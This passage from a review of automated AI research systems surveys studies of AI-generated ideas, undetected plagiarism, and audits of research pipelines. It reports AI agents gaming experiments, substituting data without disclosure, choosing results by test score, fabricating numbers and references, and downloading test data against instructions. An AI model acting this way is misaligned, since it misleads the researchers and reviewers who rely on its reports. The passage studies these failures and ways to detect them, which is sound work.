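Si and colleagues also checked whether the ideas that scored best as proposals still scored best after they were carried out. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict it. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. Among the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. These figures are rough because each group had only about twenty ideas and the reviewers disagreed with each other. Still, a lab that funded the top-rated proposals would have done about as well by choosing at random, whether the proposals came from humans or AI.

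A high rating for a proposal therefore gives an auditor very weak evidence about the finished project. However, ideas about prompting take few resources to test, and experts may be better at predicting results in areas where experiments follow from well-understood theory.

### Old methods in new words

The reviewers in 2024 spent about half an hour on each idea and scored novelty as one of several criteria. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume that each document had copied its method and to look for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from the 2024 generator, four examples that its developers had published, and ten papers from The AI Scientist.

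On the experts' five-point scale, a 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a large part of it came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and emailed the earlier papers' authors to check. Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Another six cases, which would raise the total to 36%, remained unconfirmed because Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The experts considered only two documents completely original. The confirmed cases included two of the four published examples from the 2024 study and three of the ten AI Scientist papers.

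One of the published examples proposed a method built around a "resonance graph" to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. An existing paper had used the same method but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table showing how strongly each pair of items is connected. The other steps matched too, and the earlier paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs. The reviewers in 2024 had not noticed the overlap.

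People who expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and authors have some interest in finding that others copied them. In four cases, though, these authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more, and the published figures include those corrections. A bigger weakness is that nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way. Human researchers also reinvent and borrow ideas, so the study cannot show how much worse the models are.

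All the proposals had passed an automatic novelty check. The generator searched Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, picked the ten most similar papers, and used a language model to judge whether any was substantially the same as the proposal. The check removed about 1% of proposals. The AI Scientist's filter works in much the same way.

To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 real papers as new proposals. A language model given both the proposal and its source recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% of the copies and GPT-4o caught 69%. The models were fairly good at comparing two texts but worse at finding the source. A model takes its search terms from the proposal, so a disguised term such as "resonance graph" is unlikely to lead it to a paper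 about adjacency matrices.

Turnitin, a commercial service that looks for matching text, caught none of the 36 disguised papers, since rewording leaves little text to match. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by meaning, also caught none. Real cases are probably harder to catch, because a generator may blend several sources, while each of these disguised papers had only one. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% came with a description of how the system verifies novelty.

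### Newer models and automatic judges

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals were 18% as similar to the human papers as the human papers were to each other. They often addressed the same problem as a human paper but seldom proposed the same solution. For example, one human paper adapted a model to a changing environment by training a small add-on, while an AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and had it look up stored examples.

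A proposal that resembles no published paper could still be excellent, so eleven reviewers also assessed 96 proposals and 96 of the papers without being told which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation, 9 lower on contribution and 20 lower on expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper had the lowest expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success.

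This fits the earlier finding that AI ideas look better than they perform, but the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Researchers who publish a paper have already run their experiments and could drop whatever failed. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so they were not really blind to the source. Expected success is itself a prediction rather than an experimental result. Zhong and colleagues also did not test the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

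Developers would like language models to rate ideas, because experts are slow and expensive. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 comparisons of AI-written ideas from 105 computer scientists and tested 14 models as judges. The best model agreed with the experts on overall quality 72.56% of the time, and the models had particular trouble judging feasibility. Of the five scaffolds tested with DeepSeek V3.2, one raised the model from seventh place to second, and the other four made its ideas worse.

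Novelty is especially difficult for automatic judges. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models' verdicts with expert judgments on 1,381 ideas and found that the models rarely called an idea either highly novel or not novel at all. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers. In a small test in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), an expert compared 30 AI-written ideas with ideas already known to be novel, preferred the latter every time, and considered none of the AI ideas novel. Claude Opus 4.6 had preferred the AI idea in 25 of these pairs, but the researchers chose those 25 because the model had failed on them, so they do not show how often it fails.

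### Learning from experiments

If ratings of untested ideas are unreliable, an idea generator could learn from experimental results instead. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns an idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. Their two tasks were to improve the mathematical accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights and to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

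The generator worked in ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, it wrote some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and others by looking for something different. Accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford course had reached on the same problem. Training time on the other task fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. This method also clearly beat writing the same number of ideas all at once and keeping the best.

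The mathematics score needs some caution because the team chose the best of about 500 ideas by their accuracy on validation questions and reported that same accuracy. Luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 21 points, but it could easily explain a lead of 0.6 over the student. The winning idea was also modest. It removed two parts of a standard training method and carefully tuned the settings.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it produces more outputs that score highly. The average score of its ideas went up, but the best score did not. Complicated ideas crashed more often and scored nothing when they did, so the model learned to propose simpler ones. On the speed task, versions of two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 by the end.

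Models can also game an experiment. During early development, they several times changed the code in a way that let the trained model see the text it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the parts of the program that measured the result. Experiments also don't show whether an idea is new. Some of the ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, although the generator had no search tool. Si and colleagues see this as a sign that models can contribute at the research frontier, and they left novelty for others to assess. They also did not test whether the winning ideas help larger models.

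Running every idea takes a lot of compute. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes an approach that uses less, in which a second model predicts the results of most experiments and the model that generates the ideas learns from those predictions. The generator can therefore also learn the second model's mistakes.

### Questions that agents chose themselves

In all these studies, people set the topic or the task. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) left the choice of question to an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. The instructions gave only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with public data. The agent listed recent technologies, looked for problems they might help with, and wrote at least 15 candidate questions per run. It discarded any question that had no data to check the answer against or whose answer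 followed from the definitions. A second model criticised the top five, and a third reran the finished study and reviewed the paper.

Fujimura reported all five runs, which avoids the selection that complicated The AI Scientist's workshop trial. Each run produced a complete paper without research advice from a person. However, the topics were narrow. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data, although no run had access to the others. One paper examined whether such data help match wetlands that flood in similar ways.

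The research area depended heavily on the instructions. In earlier test runs, Fujimura had set the field to computer science, and in one of them almost half the candidates were about storage, caching or compression, the same things the instructions had limited in the agent's own work. After Fujimura replaced the field with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates in the next run were about such problems.

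The reviewing model gave the five papers 2 or 3 out of 5 for novelty. Two other models, which read only the papers, gave averages of 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. These ratings are weak evidence because language models tend to give middling novelty scores to almost anything. None of the papers was about machine learning. Fujimura plans a separate evaluation by people.

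## A controlled test for hidden flaws in AI-run research

The AI Scientist's developers found the overlapping data in its workshop paper by inspecting the code. A single case like this shows that a pipeline can make a basic mistake, but not how often it happens. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments on two pipelines to look for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data into development, reporting whichever measure looks best, and picking the final result by test score. Human researchers do all of these things too, and the resulting paper can look normal.

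### The two systems

One of the systems was the 2025 version of The AI Scientist. The other was Agent Laboratory (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to carry out a person's research idea instead of inventing its own. Its agents have the roles of a research group. A "PhD student" searches the literature and plans the experiments with a "postdoc", two "engineers" prepare the data and write code, and a "professor" helps write the paper. Producing a paper with GPT-4o as the language model cost $2.33.

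During the experiments, Agent Laboratory repeatedly edits or rewrites a program and runs it. If the program crashes, the system gets three attempts to repair it. If it works, another language model reads the research plan, the code and the output, and scores how well the program carries out the plan, from 0 to 1. The system keeps a pool of the highest-scoring programs and builds on those. According to Yamada and colleagues, the language model that chooses among The AI Scientist's programs considers performance figures, how training progressed and the quality of the graphs. In both systems, the model that judges the programs has access to the experimental results.

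Schmidgall and colleagues had ten PhD students review 15 papers that Agent Laboratory wrote without human help. The students gave an average overall score of 3.8 out of 10. An automated reviewer, adapted from the one in The AI Scientist, gave the same papers an average of 6.1, slightly above the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS.

Luo and colleagues used each system's default language models, but replaced The AI Scientist's coding model, which was no longer available, with OpenAI's o3-mini. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current pipelines. Two systems are also too few to represent the field even as it was in 2025. But some of the causes are in the scaffolds, and a better language model would not automatically remove them.

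### An invented task

The experiments used symbolic pattern reasoning, a task that Luo and colleagues invented. Each example is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether a sequence belongs to the target group. A rule might, for example, require at least two red symbols. The pipeline has to develop a method that learns from labelled examples to classify sequences.

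The researchers invented a task because results on a well-known benchmark would have been hard to interpret. Training data includes information about such benchmarks, so a language model may have learned which are easy, what scores are normal, or even some of the answers. If a pipeline did suspiciously well, nobody could tell whether it had cheated during the experiment or its language model had been trained on the data. Inventing the task also meant that the researchers knew the correct label for every sequence, so they could set the difficulty and add errors in exact amounts.

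### Choosing benchmarks

To test for the first flaw, Luo and colleagues created 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty and told each system to choose four. The instructions included the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which revealed the easy ones. A control version of the instructions did not mention previous scores. Readers of a finished paper would see only the four chosen datasets and might never learn about the other 16.

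Agent Laboratory went through this step 1,000 times with the scores and 1,000 times without them. It made a clear choice in 945 of the runs with scores, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever order the researchers had put them in. Without the scores, the figure was 79.6%. A random choice of four from the 20 would produce that set once in 4,845 tries. If the list had happened to run from easiest to hardest, the effect on the paper would have been the same as if the system had picked easy datasets on purpose, even though it was not trying to make its results look good.

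The AI Scientist wrote 1,000 research proposals for each version. Only about a third followed the instruction to name their datasets. Among these, the proposals written without previous scores spread their choices fairly evenly across the difficulty levels, with 18% at the easiest level. When the scores were visible, 47% of the choices were at the easiest level, and the share at the two hardest levels fell from about 42% to 25%.

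The instructions may have encouraged the system to favour the easy datasets. They told it to explain how its choices fitted "your algorithm's strengths" and to demonstrate improvements over the previous scores. A person might have done the same with those instructions. The control version presumably dropped both the previous scores and the request to beat them, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

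### Looking for leaked test data

The test for data leakage relied on deliberately wrong labels. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets without telling the systems. In half of the runs, they also flipped labels in the training set. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would still be marked wrong on every test example with a flipped label, so its accuracy should be about 80% when 20% of the labels are flipped. With 10,000 test examples, chance typically moves this figure by only about 0.4 percentage points. A score well above 80% would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

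None of the 20 runs of either system showed leakage in this sense, but both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data. The AI Scientist reported an accuracy of 100% in three runs and 97.48% in another where the limit was 70%. The code showed that it had substituted a smaller sample or new data of its own in five runs, and some of the papers did not mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed neither substitution. In one of them, it logged faster training and prototyping as its reason.

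Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback rewards shortcuts to high scores without enforcing the experimental plan. Shortcuts are normal in a first trial, but here they ended up in the final results. The impossible scores revealed some of these cases only because the researchers had set the limit themselves, whereas 97% on an ordinary benchmark might look like a good result.

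In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that these systems look at test data during training. The experiments did not show this, but they did show that test scores influence which result a system selects.

The invented task also removed one common route for leakage, because its test labels were not on the internet. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, November 2026) describes a research system that records a checkpoint after every step. On a public benchmark about the effects of mutations in proteins, an early run downloaded test data despite instructions not to. The team found the download in the records, went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the later work with the relevant sites blocked. They also excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the benchmark comparison because it had retrieved the labels and scores from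 the internet. The absence of leakage in the 2025 study is therefore weak evidence about what pipelines do with public data.

### Choosing a measure of success

Most tasks allow several measures of success, and a researcher can compute them all and report the most flattering one. This selective reporting is hard to prove with ordinary measures, because there may be a good reason to prefer one. Luo and colleagues therefore defined two equally reasonable measures.

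Shape-weighted accuracy gives each sequence a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it, from one to four. The score is the total weight of the correctly classified sequences divided by the total weight of all sequences. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. The researchers flipped 30% of the test labels either among sequences with four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more, or among sequences with four colours, which lowers the colour-weighted score more. A simple baseline method scored 68.0% by shape and 71.5% by colour in the first case, and 66.6% and 61.6% in the second. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher figure.

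Neither system did this consistently. What Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on the wording of its instructions. When they listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure was less flattering. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape measure, which was more flattering in those runs. The logs of the shape-first runs show that the system chose its measure while planning, before it had any results.

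The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and only the shape measure in two. In the other 16 it reported something else instead, such as the training loss or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. With ten runs for each combination of flipped labels and wording, they would probably have detected a strong preference for flattering results but could have missed a weak one. A measure chosen for no good reason can still make two papers impossible to compare.

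### Selecting by test score

The clearest flaw was in how the systems chose among their own experiments. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Candidate 1 had the best training, validation and test scores, candidate 2 the next best, and so on. They then made a second version of each set, reversing only the test scores so that candidate 1 had the worst and candidate 5 the best.

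Anyone who chose by validation score, as a researcher should, would pick the same candidate from both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best validation score) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
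| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst validation score) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose candidate 5 from the original sets, but chose it about half the time once that candidate had the best test score. The effect on Agent Laboratory was smaller, but still much too large to be chance. Agent Laboratory's score is supposed to measure how well a program follows the plan, but the language model that gives the score could also see the test results.

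The reversed scores were extreme, so a careful person who saw excellent validation results next to terrible test results might reasonably suspect a bug and avoid that candidate. The experiment also does not measure how much the flaw inflated the results in actual papers. It does show that both systems use test scores to choose a candidate, when they should not have those scores yet. A developer could fix this in the scaffold by hiding the test scores until the choice is final.

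### The best of many equal runs

A pipeline that runs a method many times and reports only the highest test score will make the method look better than it is. The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose every run is equally good and the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

For a run to be the best of *n* with a score of *x*, it has to land on *x* while the other *n* − 1 runs all land below it. In units of the standard deviation, the probability density of landing on *x* is φ(*x*), and the chance that any one run lands below it is Φ(*x*). Any of the *n* runs could be the winner, so the expected highest score is

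*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

where the integral covers all values of *x*. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives the expected distance between the highest and lowest scores as 3.078 standard deviations for 10 runs and 5.015 for 100. Since the distribution is symmetric, the highest score is on average half that distance above the mean, which is 1.539 standard deviations for 10 runs and 2.508 for 100. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.163 for five runs, the number of candidates in the experiment above. Multiplying by 0.5 turns these into percentage points.

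| Number of equally good runs | Average amount by which the best looks too good | Chance that the best looks at least 1 point too good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2% |
| 5 | 0.58 points | 11% |
| 10 | 0.77 points | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 points | 90% |

With 100 runs, a method no better than the baseline will appear to beat it by 1.25 points on average if the researcher runs the baseline only once. Going from 10 runs to 100 adds less than half a point of inflation, but a pipeline can do the extra runs overnight, and many published improvements are no bigger than this.

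Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead may be genuine. Variants of the same program also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the spread of their scores and therefore the inflation. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this inflation on about 2,000 tabular datasets using AUC, which shows how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average, and choosing among different model settings by their test scores raised it by 0.040. Half of the datasets had fewer than about 1,900 rows, and the gain from choosing a seed disappeared at around 5,000 rows, so the problem is worst where researchers have little data.

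The AI Scientist's repeat runs with new seeds remove the part of the best-scoring method's lead that came from a lucky seed. But they use the same test examples, so the researcher needs new test data to correct for a method that happened to suit those examples.

### Auditing with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four flaws. For each flaw, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the flaw and half without. The systems' own output contained few or no cases of leakage and metric misuse, so they planted some. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

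The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its instructions named the flaw and listed signs of it. In one condition it received the task description and the paper, and in the other it also received the code and the trace logs.

| Flaw | Flawed projects caught, paper only | Sound projects flagged, paper only | Flawed projects caught, with code and logs | Sound projects flagged, with code and logs |
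|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time with the code and logs. Accuracy improved most for leakage, which an auditor can often find in the lines of code that divide up the data. Selection by test score remained the hardest to catch, because finding it requires comparing the reported result with every abandoned experiment.

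Even with all the artifacts, the auditor missed 22% of the flawed projects and flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one submission in ten had a given flaw, a conference using this auditor would get three or four false alarms for every real case it caught. The conference would also have to check for all four flaws, and each check would add more false alarms.

Stronger auditors do better on a narrower task. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims the auditor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect audit scores 1. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.268 with only the report and 0.965 with the full research record. The auditor in the 2025 study went from 0.48 to 0.75. The two tests are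 not directly comparable, because an auditor can check an altered number against the record, while deciding whether a benchmark was a fair choice takes judgment.

How a system stores its records also mattered. Queen and colleagues edited a coding agent's report to remove a warning that the agent had used the same validation set both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Reusing the set this way resembles the fourth flaw. All three auditors given the edited report missed the omission. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

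A result can also be wrong when the report, the results file and the run log all agree. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* includes a test of a program that traces reported numbers to their sources. The program caught all 49 cases in which these records disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and correctly identified the fault in 21.

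### Requiring the artifacts

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require trace logs and code with every AI-generated paper, and that developers release both. Their audit experiment is good evidence that these logs and code contain information missing from the paper.

Human reviewers may need help to use research records. Queen and colleagues gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper that their system had written. Four of them had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the research records and an AI agent that could search them, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were tiny and the developers were testing their own product, but the difference is large. A conference that required the records without giving reviewers tools or extra time might gain little.

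Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement would also miss anything the logs leave out. A log usually covers one run of a pipeline. A developer could run the whole pipeline 100 times and submit the best paper with its complete and accurate log, and the files would not show the other 99 runs. To catch this, a venue would also have to ask how many times the developer ran the pipeline and have some way to check the answer.

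## ResearchArena and ScientistTwo: checking papers against their code

Two projects from 2026 checked large sets of AI-written papers against their code and reached very different conclusions. Researchers at Cornell University had coding agents write 117 papers and judged none good enough for a leading conference. Google reported that its system, ScientistTwo, had beaten published results on 86 of 107 problems, and that every paper in its final audit had passed four integrity checks. ScientistTwo costs far more to run and uses newer models, which may explain part of the difference. The two teams also checked for different things.

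### 117 papers at $9 each

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested three general-purpose coding agents: Claude Code running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code on K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Newer models have since replaced all three. The team's scaffold, ResearchArena, gave an agent short guidelines and one of 13 computer-science topics, such as computer vision or operating systems. The agent then chose a question, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote the paper, reviewing its own work along the way. Each agent did this three times per topic, at an average cost of about $9 per paper.

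The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, scored every paper on the ICLR scale. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files. They focused on integrity, because they could check it objectively, and left novelty to the AI reviewers.

The Stanford reviewer, judging the manuscripts alone, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, just above the 5.42 it gave human ICLR submissions. Papers from FARS, a research pipeline from the company Analemma, averaged 5.06. Analemma reported spending $104,000 on FARS, or roughly $1,040 per paper.

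### Why the paper-only scores mean little

The Stanford reviewer could barely distinguish accepted human papers from rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it 200 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Claude Code's average lies between these two averages, but they are so close together that we can infer little from this about the quality of its papers.

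The human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52 points, but this comparison is biased towards the human reviewers because the conference used their scores to make its decisions. The second committee in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, which had a balanced accuracy of 66%, is a fairer standard. The Stanford reviewer gives no formal verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read its reviews and labelled each one as an acceptance or a rejection. By their labels, it accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of 62%. Like The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, it is nearly as accurate as people by this measure but much more lenient.

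According to Zhang and colleagues, the Stanford reviewer rewards polished framing, plausible ideas that would not work, and honest-looking negative results. Rejected ICLR papers are probably polished too, so polish does little to distinguish them from accepted ones. The same weakness appears when papers are compared by topic. The Stanford reviewer scored Kimi Code's papers on topics that need graphics processors, such as image generation, higher than its other papers, but the reviewers who saw the files scored them lower. The team suggests that agents can easily write a normal-looking paper in these popular fields but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

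### Three ways the experiments failed

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score from agents that saw the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or settings did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
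| Papers with experiments that departed from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Average time per paper | 13.0 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.1 hours |

The fall in scores once reviewers saw the files is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers also changed. Across all the papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69. Kimi Code gave Claude Code's papers an average of 6.2, higher than the Stanford reviewer did. These agents also reviewed no human papers, so their scores have no baseline. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence, because whether a number matches the results file is a factual question.

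Zhang and colleagues call a result fabricated if the reported numbers differ from the files, or if the paper describes settings or components that the code lacks. In one blatant case, Kimi Code wrote a paper on adapting image classifiers to new conditions. The desired scores were written into the paper's code, which generated the "result" of each run by picking random numbers close to them. In a less extreme case, Claude Code wrote that it had tested its ideas about compilers on 87 benchmarks, but the files supported only 20.

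AI reviewers can miss such a mismatch even when they have the files. They were told to automatically reject any paper whose numbers did not match, yet they gave the compiler paper an average score of 5.33, well above the average for Claude Code's papers.

Codex rarely misreported anything, partly because it attempted less. In one paper, it tested whether text about the type of damage in a picture helps a model classify the picture, but it used a single model and one small image collection, which is too little to support a general answer. The agents' guidelines may have contributed to underpowered experiments like this. They called for a fixed random seed, but relying on one seed was among the reasons for labeling an experiment underpowered.

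The third failure is a mismatch between plan and execution, in which an agent leaves out or changes something it planned or described, such as a baseline or an ablation. This failure overlaps with fabrication. In a Kimi Code paper on assigning work to processors, bugs affected how the program classified tasks, and the results included migrations that should not have happened if the method worked as described. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them.

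Better hardware did not fix these problems. When the team gave Codex eight faster graphics processors instead of one, the average score from the agents that saw the files fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

Some faults are not visible in the files. Claude Code wrote a paper on how data-cleaning steps affect each other without citing or comparing against ShapleyPipe, a very similar earlier study. The agents that saw the files gave this paper 5.33 too. All three agents tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when the same paper mentioned newer ones.

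Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. The highest average score from the agents that saw the files was 6.0, for a Claude Code paper on computer vision. These agents were told to use 8 as the threshold for acceptance, which is too strict, because the accepted ICLR papers averaged 6.54 with human reviewers. But even the best AI-written paper scored below that average, and the faults in the files are hard to dispute, so the conclusion is probably right for these models, which had only a minimal scaffold.

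### How ScientistTwo works

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate pipeline that starts from a published paper and its code. A language model lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes fixes and ranks them by novelty. The system reruns the published method on part of the benchmark to get a baseline, then tries two ideas per round for up to four rounds. After each test, a language-model critic decides whether to drop the idea, adjust it or run it on the full benchmark.

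The system picks the best successful idea and runs ablations on it. It then writes a paper and submits it to ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer that some of the same Google researchers developed. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the system runs more experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper, for up to two rounds. Another model can then send the idea itself back for improvement. The process takes two to three days and costs $3,765 on average, about 400 times as much as a ResearchArena paper.

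The ablations were useful in a project on recognising images unlike those a model was trained on. The system's first idea, Procrustes-DS, had five components and was named after two of them. One of those two, which aligned the network's layers, improved detection by only 0.01 percentage points, and another component made detection much worse on similar-looking images. The system removed or replaced all five components and listed the changes in its report, but kept the original name.

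### What beating a published result proves

The 107 problems came from papers at NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026. Nam and colleagues chose them using the benchmarks and filters of AutoSOTA, another automated research system. The filters include a check that the original results are reproducible. ScientistTwo therefore began with a defined problem, working code, a way to measure success and a good solution to improve on. The original researchers had to produce at least the solution themselves. Improving on that solution is useful, but a narrower achievement than writing the original paper.

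Among the 86 successes, the average improvement was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so some very large gains must have pulled up the average. Relative improvements also depend heavily on the choice of measure, so averaging them across 86 different tasks gives a number with little meaning. For example, the final version of Procrustes-DS raised a detection score from the published 99.30% to 99.56%, a relative improvement of 0.3%. On the same images, it lowered an error rate from 3.76% to 2.17%, an improvement of 42%.

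ScientistTwo also picks its best idea by its score on the full benchmark, then reports that same score in the paper. Because it tries up to eight ideas and several versions of each, some of the reported improvement may be luck. In the image project, the system evaluated its first design on the test images, redesigned the method in response, and reported the new results on the same images. Luck is unlikely to explain the largest gains, though.

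In ScientistTwo's favour, it does not accept an idea on a higher score alone. In a project on medical measurements over time, its new method beat the baseline on five of six metrics. The critic traced the gain to two standard training techniques rather than the new mechanism, and rejected the method. AutoSOTA had used one of the same techniques, along with a larger model, and counted the result as a 4.45% gain.

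Nam and colleagues also describe an AutoSOTA "improvement" that only changed how information was displayed to the language model doing the scoring. When AutoSOTA reran that evaluation, the score was slightly below the baseline. ScientistTwo's rules forbid changes to the evaluation. This account comes from the developers of a rival system, but it illustrates how a pipeline can exceed a baseline score without improving anything.

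### Who ran the integrity checks

The checks come from Meng and colleagues of the same group at Google. The checks rerun the code, compare it with the paper's method section, look up every reference in academic databases and search for rule-breaking, such as answers written in advance. Language models judge the code by majority vote over several runs, and a paper fails the comparison only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in its code.

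Nam and colleagues applied these checks to the papers based on ICML problems, which make up somewhat more than half of the total. At first, all 50 papers had reproducible scores, but one broke the rules, 11 did not match their code, and 19 of 1,840 references were false. The system then discarded the rule-breaking project, corrected the references and rewrote the method sections to fit the code. The remaining 49 papers passed every check.

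Even before these repairs, the papers did much better than those from earlier systems, some of which had false-reference rates of up to 21%. The perfect final result is less informative because ScientistTwo had used much the same checks to find out what to fix, so passing them is little evidence against faults they cannot detect. No outside group repeated the audit.

The four checks test whether the code matches the text and whether the numbers are real, but not whether a comparison was fair. In the image project, an auditing agent reran the new method and reproduced every number exactly, but its instructions did not cover the baseline. The rerun also used the same trained network as the original experiment, so it could not show how much the result would change with a different random seed.

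ScientistTwo has also built on its own findings. It made a 10.9% improvement to an algorithm that splits text into the small units language models process, then improved its own version by 9.6% and the resulting version by another 8.2%. An undetected fault in the first version could have carried over into the next two.

### Who rated the papers

Most of the ratings came from two AI reviewers. ScholarPeer would have accepted 92% of ScientistTwo's 86 papers, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer 72%. ScholarPeer's figure is of little use as an evaluation because ScientistTwo revises each paper to satisfy ScholarPeer. The Stanford reviewer had no part in ScientistTwo's development. The table shows how both reviewers responded to the revisions on the ICML problems.

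| Papers | ScholarPeer score | ScholarPeer would accept | Stanford score | Stanford would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 5.2 | 47% | 5.6 | 49% |
| ScientistTwo, after one round of revision | 6.9 | 80% | 5.8 | 73% |
| ScientistTwo, after two rounds | 7.6 | 94% | 5.7 | 69% |
| Original human papers | 6.9 | 80% | 6.1 | 97% |

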